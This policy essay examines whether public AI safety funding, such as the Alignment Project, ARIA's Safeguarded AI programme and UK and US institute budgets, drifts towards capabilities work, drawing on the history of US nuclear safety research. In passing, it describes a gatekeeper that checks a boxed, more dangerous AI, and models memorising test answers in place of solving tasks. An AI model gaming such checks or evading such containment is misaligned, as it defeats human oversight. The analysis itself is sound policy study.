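In the first row, where the gap between the developers decides who wins, each takes 0.10 of extra performance when safety methods are at 0.60. When the methods improve to 1.00, the risk rises from 17 to 50 per cent because both developers speed up. If both had stayed at 0.10, it would have fallen to 10 per cent. Neither gains by speeding up, since they are still level and the prize is more likely to be lost.

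*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a richer model, in which developers divide their spending between safety, which reduces the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. A subsidy makes computing power cheaper, and developers can use that computing power for either purpose. When the developers are alike, the subsidy makes the outcome less safe if performance grows faster with extra resources than safety does. When they differ, supporting a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually makes the outcome safer, but supporting one that is only slightly more concerned often makes it less safe.

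These results are theoretical, calculated for chosen values, and apply most directly to subsidies for companies in a race. Most Alignment Project grants go to researchers who aren't in one. Their work could still have a similar effect if developers adopt it, since a published safety method makes safety cheaper for everyone.

The response could also be weaker than the one in the table, for two reasons. A law that set a minimum level of safety would limit how many checks developers could skip. The effect also depends on developers taking the risk of disaster into account. A developer that ignores the risk is already going as fast as it can, so requiring it to use a better safety method would just make its system safer. The model is therefore most worrying for developers who are careful enough to respond to safety improvements but too competitive to keep the added safety.

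Ministers see wider AI adoption as one reason to fund alignment research. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", which is lack of trust. If the research does increase trust, people will use AI more widely and for more important tasks. That could be good overall, but the total risk will fall only if each use becomes safer faster than the number and importance of uses grow.

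### Are the sums too small to matter?

Compared with private plans such as Stargate, public budgets for AI safety look too small to speed up AI, even if researchers misspent all of the money. Estimates from the RLHF debate allow a rough test of this objection. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate, or 0.36 per cent of the $10 billion that Oliver attributed to ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that about $10 billion of extra investment would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. If the effect is proportional, spending the whole fund on capabilities would bring it forward by about an hour, or by five to ten hours using Oliver's estimate of eight to 16 weeks.

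The objection is therefore strong for the direct effect of the money, but weaker for ideas, because an idea's effect need not depend on what it cost. The experiments in the 2017 paper on human feedback used between 30 minutes and five hours of people's time for each task, plus the salaries of a few researchers and the computing power. Most of the later effect came from companies that spent their own money developing the method.

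Suppose each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an idea as important for capabilities as RLHF. If Oliver is right that such an idea brings advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks, the fund's expected effect is to bring it forward by 40 to 80 hours. The odds are invented, and Christiano would estimate far fewer weeks. But on Oliver's figures, rare ideas matter more than the direct effect of misspending the whole budget. Genuine safety projects can also produce such ideas, so preventing capture would remove only part of this risk.

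Diverting even small sums to capabilities research can harm safety research. OpenAI called the Alignment Project one of the largest dedicated funds for independent alignment research so far, so rejected applicants have few other places to go. Reviewers turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals. If six of the 60 winners spent their grants on capabilities, the £2.7 million would add little to AI companies' own research, but it could have paid for about six of the rejected safety projects.

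## When building AI is itself the safety measure

Some safety programmes deliberately fund more capable AI to check other systems or defend against attacks. Such a programme can advance capabilities without anyone mislabelling a project or diverting a grant.

### Making AI safe and using AI for protection

Making AI safe means reducing the harm an AI system might itself cause, for example by monitoring it for deception. This differs from using AI to protect against other dangers, such as epidemics or hacking. British officials, for example, used leading AI models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, all since patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

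Building an AI system can be both capabilities research and safety research when the system is meant to keep another one under control. People can't inspect every action of a system that works much faster than they do, so they need automated help. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. For example, a sudoku that takes half an hour to solve may take a minute to check. So people could use answers from an AI system they don't trust, provided that something simple and reliable checks each answer first.

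A system that is good at finding answers is valuable even without the checker, which makes it hard to separate safety work from capabilities work. A rough test is to ask whether a company with no interest in safety would want a particular component. Such a company would have little use for a program that rejects unsafe plans, but it would want a model that reasons better.

### How Safeguarded AI was meant to work

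The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme combined both components. It is run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, set out a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI systems.

The programme had three technical areas. Under "scaffolding", researchers would write open-source software for describing a field, such as energy supply, mathematically. Under "machine learning", one organisation would train AI models to work with that software. Under "applications", teams would test the results in fields such as transport and healthcare.

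A made-up example of an electricity grid shows how the parts would fit together. Engineers, with help from AI assistants, write a world-model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves. They also write a safety specification, for instance that the chance of an overload on any day must stay below 1 in 10,000. A much more powerful AI system, too dangerous to connect to the grid directly, works in a sealed environment, where it writes a program for controlling the grid and a proof that the program meets the specification. If a separate checker accepts the proof, the engineers install the program, along with a more cautious backup that takes over whenever a safety check fails.

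The guarantee is a probability because the engineers are never sure of their world-model. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident in a version where a proposed plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an overload. They give the other 5 per cent to a version where demand jumps more in cold weather and the chance is 1 in 250. The overall risk is:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.00021

That is about 1 in 4,800, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. But if both versions leave out a worn transformer, the calculation is wrong and the proof does not reveal the error.

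ARIA divided the machine-learning work into four objectives: building world-models, reasoning coherently about them, verifying that plans are safe, and training control programs that perform well while staying within the safety limits. Only verification is specifically about safety. The other three require AI that is better at predicting, reasoning and planning. These are general capabilities by most definitions, although ARIA wanted them in a form that people could audit.

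ARIA also wanted better performance for its own sake. The machine-learning work was supposed to produce systems that beat uncertified ones on both performance and robustness, which would refute sceptics' claim that provably safe AI could never compete commercially. This was a sensible aim, since companies would probably not adopt a safe system that did its job badly. But it also meant that a large gain in performance would count as success for a safety programme.

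### The conditions on the £18 million award

ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, for one organisation to do all the machine-learning work in 2026 and 2027. In its April call, ARIA described the capabilities as potentially "dual-use" and warned of substantial misuse if the work succeeded. It gave this risk as its reason for unusually strict conditions.

In June, ARIA set out the final terms in a second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The recipient had to be a non-profit based in Britain, with a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not apply directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could set up an affiliated non-profit, which could share the parent's brand and take its money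 but needed a separate board and legal structure.

This may have left room for commercial influence. ARIA told AI companies that an affiliate could expand the market for their capabilities into critical infrastructure. Every applicant also needed at least £3.6 million in commitments from other funders, which could have included AI companies. ARIA tried to limit the risk by asking applicants how they would obtain money and computing power without weakening their governance, and how they would keep future profits from compromising the mission.

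For security, the recipient had to work in a protected environment and prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of concrete ideas for algorithms. It also needed a process for deciding whether to publish a paper, license a model or give anyone access to it.

ARIA's approach to intellectual property became less prescriptive. Its early notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, suggested that the organisation should keep most patentable inventions as trade secrets. By June there was no fixed rule. Applicants had to propose their own rules, using ARIA's standard terms as a default, and explain how they would stop the inventions from ending up with a different owner through a spin-off, a restructuring or an exclusive licence.

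One technical question came close to testing for differential progress. Applicants had to choose a measure for each objective, report how well existing tools scored on it, and predict the improvement over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. The answers would have shown whether a team expected to beat that trend, but not whether its work would improve safety more than reasoning, because better reasoning was one of the objectives.

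### Why ARIA cancelled the award

The deadline for applications was 1 October 2025, but ARIA never made the award. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the non-profit METR showed the same pattern. He now expected that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default". When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

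ARIA's decision to drop its largest capabilities project is evidence against drift, because a programme drifting towards capabilities would be expected to keep it. The reasoning also matches the usual argument for public safety funding, that governments should pay for what companies leave out. By then ARIA had offered up to £1 million to help teams prepare their proposals, a small loss compared with £18 million.

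The decision is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than it first appears, though. Dalrymple's stated reason was that the work had become redundant, not that it would have sped up capabilities too much. ARIA might well have gone ahead if companies had been slower. It had also always kept the option of funding nobody if no team was convincing, and Dalrymple did not discuss how strong the competing teams were. The interview is also the agency's explanation of its own decision.

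If companies would soon have built these capabilities anyway, the award would have done little good, but it would also have done little to speed up capabilities. Its main benefit would have been to keep some of the work at a safer organisation. ARIA had excluded companies because it doubted their governance and security, and it now relies on capabilities that those companies develop under their own rules. How serious a loss this was depends on how much control a small non-profit could have had. If several companies had similar models, a leak from the non-profit would have mattered less, and so would its careful decisions about what to release.

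### An open toolkit and a new target

ARIA now puts more of its effort into the toolkit from the scaffolding area. Dalrymple said ARIA would release the toolkit openly so that AI companies could use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". Formal reasoning here means writing machine-checkable mathematical statements and proofs, including proofs about computer programs.

He described this as a benefit to both sides. Companies want hard new tasks for training their models, and the toolkit would supply tasks such as verifying a firewall. The checker would give the model feedback that is difficult to exploit. A model whose sorting program is tested on 20 lists could memorise the 20 answers, but a proof has to cover every possible list. Models trained this way should then be better at using ARIA's tools, which would make the tools more useful to everyone.

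Proofs remove one way for a model to cheat, but people still have to write the right specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The engineers also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The planned use of the toolkit is the clearest evidence that the programme has drifted. Such use would be spillover that ARIA intends. The April call had already promised open-source software, but in the original plan a secure non-profit would have used the software's feedback to train its models. Under the new plan, any developer can use that feedback to train models, with no special board or security rules. ARIA had wanted secrecy for the models and algorithms rather than the toolkit, so it has not broken its earlier rules, but they no longer apply to any award.

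How much this matters depends on whether practice at proofs makes a model better at other things. If the skill stays mostly within mathematics and software verification, the main result will be more secure code. If the model also learns to follow long arguments without mistakes, it may improve at most kinds of difficult work. A funder could test this by training two copies of a model, one on the toolkit's tasks and one on an equal amount of ordinary coding practice, and comparing them on proofs and general benchmarks.

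The two decisions are in some tension. ARIA cancelled the award because companies would make progress without help, yet Dalrymple thought the toolkit could be "invaluable" to the same companies. Both can be true if companies would make that progress anyway, but the toolkit lets them make it sooner or with better methods. In that case, the more useful the toolkit is to them, the more it speeds up capabilities.

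The programme has also changed its target. In the April call, ARIA was mainly interested in harm "caused by the AI system itself". By November, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, because AI gives more people the means to attack them. He cited an American defence programme that had shown a decade earlier that formal verification could make software much more secure, and he hoped AI would make the method faster and cheaper.

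The current page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme describes "fleets of AI agents" that model and verify critical systems. An open call invites teams, including companies, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a partner organisation attacks what they build. ARIA has cancelled the programme's old machine-learning area and turned its applications area into a new one.

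This is a move from making AI safe towards using AI for protection. It isn't necessarily a move towards capabilities, since a verified firewall doesn't make any model more capable. The work is also still linked to AI safety, because Dalrymple wanted the toolkit to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects and to make groups of AI agents easier to audit. Nothing in ARIA's account suggests capture. ARIA had openly invited capabilities work from the start, announced the change, and gave the speed of AI progress as the reason, rather than profit or appeal.

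### What Britain's "AI Security" money pays for

The same distinction matters for much larger sums. In a release on 24 October 2026, HM Treasury listed £415 million of spending under the heading "AI Security". The table sorts this spending by intended purpose.

| Item | Sum | Stated purpose | Type of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Test AI systems, research their risks and develop technical standards | Making AI safe |
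| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Apply AI to detecting and monitoring biological threats | Using AI for protection |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI tools to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy | Using AI for protection |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber-defences | Using AI for protection |
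| Biological surveillance and countermeasures | £65 million | Strengthen surveillance and develop medical countermeasures for priority pathogens | Protection, with no stated use of AI |

If AI safety means making AI systems safe, £120 million of the £415 million counts, or 29 per cent. Adding the three programmes that use AI for protection brings this to £350 million, or 84 per cent. The full amount counts only if one accepts the Treasury's heading as the definition.

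AI safety could also mean protection from any danger that AI makes worse, whatever tools the defenders use. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't give an exact figure for safety funding. A software flaw is dangerous whether a person or an AI system finds it. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* says the biosecurity lab will work on a wide range of biological risks, only some of them linked to AI. Nobody can say in advance how much of the lab's budget will go to epidemics that would have happened without AI.

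Press reports used an even looser definition of safety funding. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, introduced the plans as an expansion of AI safety funding. The broadcaster CNA described a package of around £600 million as largely a defence against health and security threats from AI. The package includes a chip design academy and investment in British robotics companies, and a fifth of it is additional money for the AI Security Institute.

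The heading can also leave out safety spending. The Treasury used a different heading, "Homegrown capability", for a £60 million scheme that buys research from companies. The scheme covers AI assurance (checking and certifying that systems work as claimed) as well as health and social care, but the Treasury's release does not divide the £60 million between these uses. After the Budget, techUK put the scheme at £80 million and noted that the government's plan for independent AI assurance still had no dedicated funding.

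### What the Budget confirmed

The Budget followed on 28 October. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) and Professional Security reported the same sums for the AI Security Institute, the biosecurity initiative and the two cyber programmes, so the £415 million appears to be unchanged. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute received £240 million in the government's June 2025 spending review. The £120 million is on top of that, though the two sums may cover different years.

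Professional Security also listed £154 million to strengthen cyber-defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. It is unclear whether the £154 million includes the £130 million for the two cyber programmes. The new unit deals with harm from AI systems themselves, so its funding counts as spending on making AI safe, even if much of its work turns out to be emergency response rather than research. If its £40 million is additional, 35 per cent of the total (£160 million of £455 million) would go to making AI safe. techUK's later summary still gives a total of "£415m+" and doesn't mention the unit, so this higher share is uncertain.

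None of the spending on defensive uses of AI is capture, because the government announced that it would use AI to find software flaws and detect diseases. Most of this work is also not capabilities research, since a model that recognises a new virus in hospital data may be useless for anything else.

Some of the money could still advance general capabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre imagines "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks in real time, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. An agent that can find flaws in unfamiliar software has to read code, form a plan and keep to it over many steps. If the government buys existing agents, it does little to advance their capabilities beyond giving their developers another customer. If companies use the Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund to train better agents,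 the same skills may be useful in ordinary products.

The biosecurity lab has closer ties to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution, mostly in credits for computing and for using their models. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. Credits for a company's models can't pay for a rival's, so the lab's scientists will have a strong reason to build their methods around OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. The companies could learn from this where their models fail at biology, which would be useful to them commercially but could also help them prevent misuse.

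Using AI for protection also creates new safety problems. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supported the Cyber Shield but warned that a wrong defensive action could do as much damage as an attack, especially in medical and other critical systems. If an agent mistook a software update for an intruder and disconnected a hospital's computers, a security programme would have caused an AI safety failure. The agents will need to be tested for such failures before they go into service, but the Treasury mentioned no separate sum for this in its description of the £60 million.

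## How governments and agencies redirect safety programmes

ARIA's programme changed because its director decided that companies would soon do the work anyway. Changes can also come from higher up. A minister can rewrite a programme's mandate, a president can replace its head, and an agency can give the programme's money to another project. The researchers may care about safety as much as before but no longer have the money or authority to work on it.

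Redirecting a safety programme is often not capture, but it can still leave safety work undone. The best records of how this happens come from nuclear power.

### One agency with two jobs

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. J. Samuel Walker described the results in *Containing the Atom* (1992), an official history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation.

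The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff decided whether a power plant was safe enough to license. The agency's Division of Reactor Development and Technology developed new reactors and also ran the safety experiments. Its director from late 1964 was Milton Shaw, a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had built America's nuclear navy. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), the regulators had no research budget of their own, so they depended on Shaw's division for experiments.

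In 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a 515-megawatt nuclear plant, and within two years manufacturers were designing plants of 1,000 megawatts. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it could melt if a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped. Engineers had relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity, but by 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission's experts realised that a melted core in a large plant might break through it. Safety then depended on emergency cooling systems, which send water to the core after a pipe breaks, and nobody had tested one in a real reactor accident.

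In 1963 the AEC's contractor in Idaho, Phillips Petroleum, had begun a $19.4 million programme called the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. Operators would run a small reactor, cut off its cooling water and measure what happened. They expected to do this in the winter of 1968.

### Money moved, money refused and money held back

In the mid-1960s the AEC spent more than $30 million a year on safety research for light-water reactors, the water-cooled type that utilities were buying. Between 1968 and 1971 it spent about $23 million a year, according to the NRC history. Over the same period it increased its spending on safety for the fast breeder, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970, which raised its share of the combined total from about 18 to 23 per cent.

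Shaw moved some of this money. He cut light-water research to pay for research on breeder safety, although he knew that important questions about light-water reactors were still open. He can't have moved more than light-water research lost, which was a little over $7 million a year, or more than breeder safety received. The transfer could therefore explain nearly all of the fall in 1970, but not in 1969. It explains less if breeder safety already had some funding in the mid-1960s.

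The AEC also requested large increases for safety research that it did not receive. The Bureau of the Budget was looking for savings because the Vietnam War and new social programmes had become expensive, and it asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. The NRC history says that the bureau refused the increases but did not insist on cuts. A later passage, however, describes the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asking the bureau in 1971 to restore money it had cut. The bureau offered $2 million. George Kavanagh, the official above Shaw, thought the AEC needed another $30 million to $40 million, at least four times what breeder safety had received in 1970. By that measure the refusals did more damage than the transfers, although Kavanagh gave his estimate during a public controversy, when a large request was easier to justify.

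LOFT also did not receive all the money Congress had approved for it. Idaho National Laboratory describes the funds as "held back or stinted". Some people in Idaho thought Shaw was taking LOFT's money for the breeder, but the laboratory's history reports this only as their opinion. The NRC history gives some reason to doubt it, since LOFT's allocations rose gradually while other light-water experiments lost funding. The contractor had to stop some of those experiments and lay off researchers.

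The documented transfer was from one kind of safety research to another, so it doesn't meet the test for capture. Neither history shows Shaw spending light-water safety money on improving breeders' performance. But the AEC needed answers about breeder safety mainly because it wanted to build breeders. It moved safety money to the technology it was most eager to develop, while safety questions remained about the light-water reactors that utilities were already ordering. The equivalent in AI would be an agency that cut safety research on models already in use to pay for the safety tests a new model needed before release.

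### Why the AEC preferred the breeder

Shaw was doing what his superiors wanted. Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, called the breeder "indispensable", and Seaborg described it in 1970 as "a priority national goal". The NRC history concludes that even strong protests from the regulators would have been futile, because the commissioners supported Shaw's division of the money.

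The AEC also used the breeder's appeal to argue for its budget. When the Bureau of the Budget questioned the cost of safety research, the AEC defended it as the minimum required but predicted that spending on light-water reactors would fall within a few years. Most research money would then go to breeders, which the AEC said could supply almost unlimited cheap energy. This is unusually direct evidence that the agency favoured the more exciting technology, though it also suggests a sincere belief that the country would need breeders once other fuels ran short.

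Shaw also had a safety argument. He believed that high engineering standards and reliable backup systems would prevent a meltdown, so it was wasteful to study in detail how one would unfold. Reactor manufacturers went further, telling the AEC that their designs were already safe and that its research dealt too much with unlikely accidents. They refused when the agency asked them to pay for more of the research.

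*Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, an opinion article in Physics Today, blames Shaw for narrowing the whole civilian programme to the breeder, with lasting consequences for safety. Its author had worked in a reactor division at Los Alamos that the government dissolved in those years. The budget figures can support only part of the charge, because it also concerns alternative reactor designs that the country never developed.

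The breeder explains even less of what happened to LOFT. Shaw stopped work when it was about 10 per cent complete because he thought poor parts would spoil the results. In 1967 the AEC changed LOFT's purpose from letting an accident run its course to testing whether emergency cooling would stop it, which required redesigning the reactor. Construction halted from May 1968 to October 1970. The NRC history puts much of the blame on bad management at Phillips and says tight budgets were probably not the main cause. The laboratory's history says that Shaw unfairly blamed Phillips for a delay he had caused himself. Both are official histories, and they reflect different sides of the quarrel.

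### What the missing research would have told regulators

In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply, steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break.

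The equipment was smaller than a real plant and had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, which gave the water other routes to the core. But the calculations manufacturers used to show their plants were safe had not predicted the result. Around the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal tubes holding the fuel could swell more and become brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers claimed.

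The regulators set up a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer. He soon learned that eight of the 12 researchers working on support for LOFT would lose their jobs unless more money came. The Idaho team had also taken apart the equipment from the four tests to build a better version, and had no money to reassemble it. Hanauer asked where else he and his colleagues were in trouble without knowing it.

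The AEC tried to keep the results inside the agency until the Washington Post reported them in May 1971. In June it issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which were expected to make two Florida reactors run 7 or 8 per cent below full power. It then had more than 50 plant applications under review and had to judge them without the data LOFT was supposed to provide.

The cooling problems later proved solvable, and several other experiments had gone as predicted, so the neglect of safety research didn't lead to a disaster. But it left regulators guessing about plants they had to license, and the AEC lost much of the public's trust because of the attempt at secrecy.

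### The split of 1974

Critics had long objected that one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Walker and Wellock, 2024, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024*). It assigned reactor development, including the breeder, to a new energy research agency. The act also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to compete with the breeder programme for money inside a division devoted to building reactors.

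LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, about ten years after the original date. It is hard to say how much the split helped, because construction had already resumed in 1970 and the AEC had issued its final rules on emergency cooling in December 1973, after a two-year public hearing. Public alarm in 1971 had also made safety research more urgent before the split. A separate regulator still needs Congress to give it enough money, and the refusals to fund safety research in the 1960s had come from outside the AEC.

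### Britain's turn towards safety

A government can also redirect money from capabilities to safety, as Britain did in 2023. That April it announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The taskforce was meant to make them safe and reliable, but also to build Britain's own capability and bring the technology into public services. If it had spent most of its money on the last two aims, it would mainly have been a programme for building and adopting AI.

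The emphasis of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce changed within months of its creation in 2023. In June the government made Ian Hogarth its chair and gave him a brief centred on safety. Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay warning against a race to build "God-like" AI, recruited researchers to test the most advanced models. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety. The institute kept the safety research, and the science department took back the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities.

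Ministers made this change without new legislation, and a later government could turn a safety programme towards capabilities in the same way. The stated mission, leadership and work all changed along with the name. The change also separated safety research from the promotion of AI within the department, a little like the American split of 1974, but the separation was weaker because the same minister was still responsible for both.

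### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle linked the change to the government's plans for economic growth, but he also said the institute's work would not change.

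The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting society as it comes to rely on AI. More than 300 groups had applied. The winning projects included risk training for union workers, the use of AI agents in judicial decisions, and the privacy problems of AI in wearable devices. Few of these fit a narrow idea of security. Judging by their titles, none of the projects mainly aimed to make general models more capable. However, one aimed at "Understanding and Improving" how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games, and agents that behave better may also be more useful.

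These grants reflect the old priorities more than the new ones, because the government announced the programme at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, before the renaming, and only the awards came after it. The Alignment Project, which began five months after the renaming, is better evidence of the new priorities. Alignment research is closer to "safety" than to "security" in the ordinary senses of those words.

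Funding has not fallen either. The first taskforce had £100 million. The institute received £240 million in the spending review of June 2025, and the package of October 2026 added £120 million. These sums cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate a yearly growth rate, but they make it unlikely that the name change was meant to disguise winding the institute down.

The institute's focus on security has probably grown. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, Transformer reported. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. But it was already testing for cyberattack skills and weapons knowledge before 2025, and those tests fit under either "safety" or "security". Its work narrowed most clearly when the government decided to leave out bias, and the money for that work did not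 visibly go to capabilities research.

### The American institute loses the word "safety"

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its mission was to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and setting standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

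The table compares the body before and after the change.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to mid-2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Lead work on AI safety and trust, and evaluate advanced models | Support innovation, set standards and measure "demonstrable risks" |
| Money from Congress | $10 million a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Other money | | $10 million loan spread over two years |
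| Published evaluations | Tests of American models before release, some jointly with Britain | Assessments of Chinese models, until the administration stopped publication in June 2026 |

Nothing like Shaw's transfer took place. Congress gave the centre $10 million a year for three years, so its budget fell slightly after inflation. A loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for computer systems, brings the centre's resources to about $15 million this year, but it is less secure than an appropriation that Congress renews.

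CAISI also seems to work on much the same risks as its predecessor. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* says that CAISI's scientists examine unreleased models from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and study whether hostile groups could use AI to help make chemical or biological weapons, or tamper with the data used to train American systems. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, said that the two bodies had "many of the same functions". Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that testing and research had continued as they had under President Biden.

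The purpose of the work has changed more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that the centre should concentrate on standards because they would "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries". A good standard can make AI both safer and easier to sell. But if the centre judged its standards mainly by how quickly they spread AI, it might avoid requirements that protected people but slowed adoption. That would move it away from safety, although a standard that speeds up adoption doesn't necessarily make any model more capable.

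The published evaluations changed as well. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart reported their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones, which also covered what the Chinese models might mean for national security. It later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Finding security flaws in a foreign model is safety work by most definitions. But a report that ranks foreign models below American ones also helps American companies, and readers learn nothing from it about the risks of the models most Americans use.

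### Three heads in four months

CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its budget. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns as head after four days. Burns had previously worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised he had worked there. If the report is right, they removed him because of a political quarrel with one company, not to move the centre towards capabilities.

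His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

A new head could drop whole lines of research, as Shaw did in Idaho, but none of the three is known to have done so at CAISI. Rapid turnover is more likely to leave a body with no one senior enough to argue for its work. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for almost three weeks. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but according to Transformer the tests had little influence on the decision. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme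 for sharing reports of software flaws between agencies. NDTV noted that the list of participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

The order to stop publishing came in June, shortly after the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. A government can have good reasons to keep test results private, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks would also help attackers. But CAISI could leave out the dangerous details and still report which risks it had tested for and how.

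Stopping publication also makes drift harder to detect. Suppose CAISI moved half its staff from testing for dangerous behaviour to comparing the performance of American and Chinese models. Until June, outsiders would have noticed the change in its reports. Now they would have to rely on anonymous sources or company documents. The budget wouldn't reveal the change to Congress either, because it would still show $10 million.

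### What Congress may pay for next

The bill to make CAISI permanent, H.R. 9363, passed the House science committee unanimously in June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, a total of $120 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year in a separate appropriations law.

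Obernolte, its sponsor, called this sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet tell how much the centre needed. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that kept the committee from exceeding $20 million. The resistance did not come from the science committee's leaders, since its Republican chairman supported a higher figure and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment, as FedScoop reported.

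The figures for fiscal 2027 are still unsettled. The Senate's version of the appropriations bill is a committee draft dated 12 November 2026, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate sum for CAISI. The centre's current budget of $10 million is less than 1 per cent of that, so officials could double or halve it without much effect on the NIST total. The stated aim of the NIST money is to keep America at the forefront of fields such as quantum information and AI.

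H.R. 9363 would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would bring back a word close to "safety" and keep "innovation". The bill's other provisions matter more, because a mandate in law would stop an administration from closing the centre by announcement, or from rewriting its purpose that way, as happened in 2025. But the mandate would not oblige companies or other agencies to act on the centre's findings.

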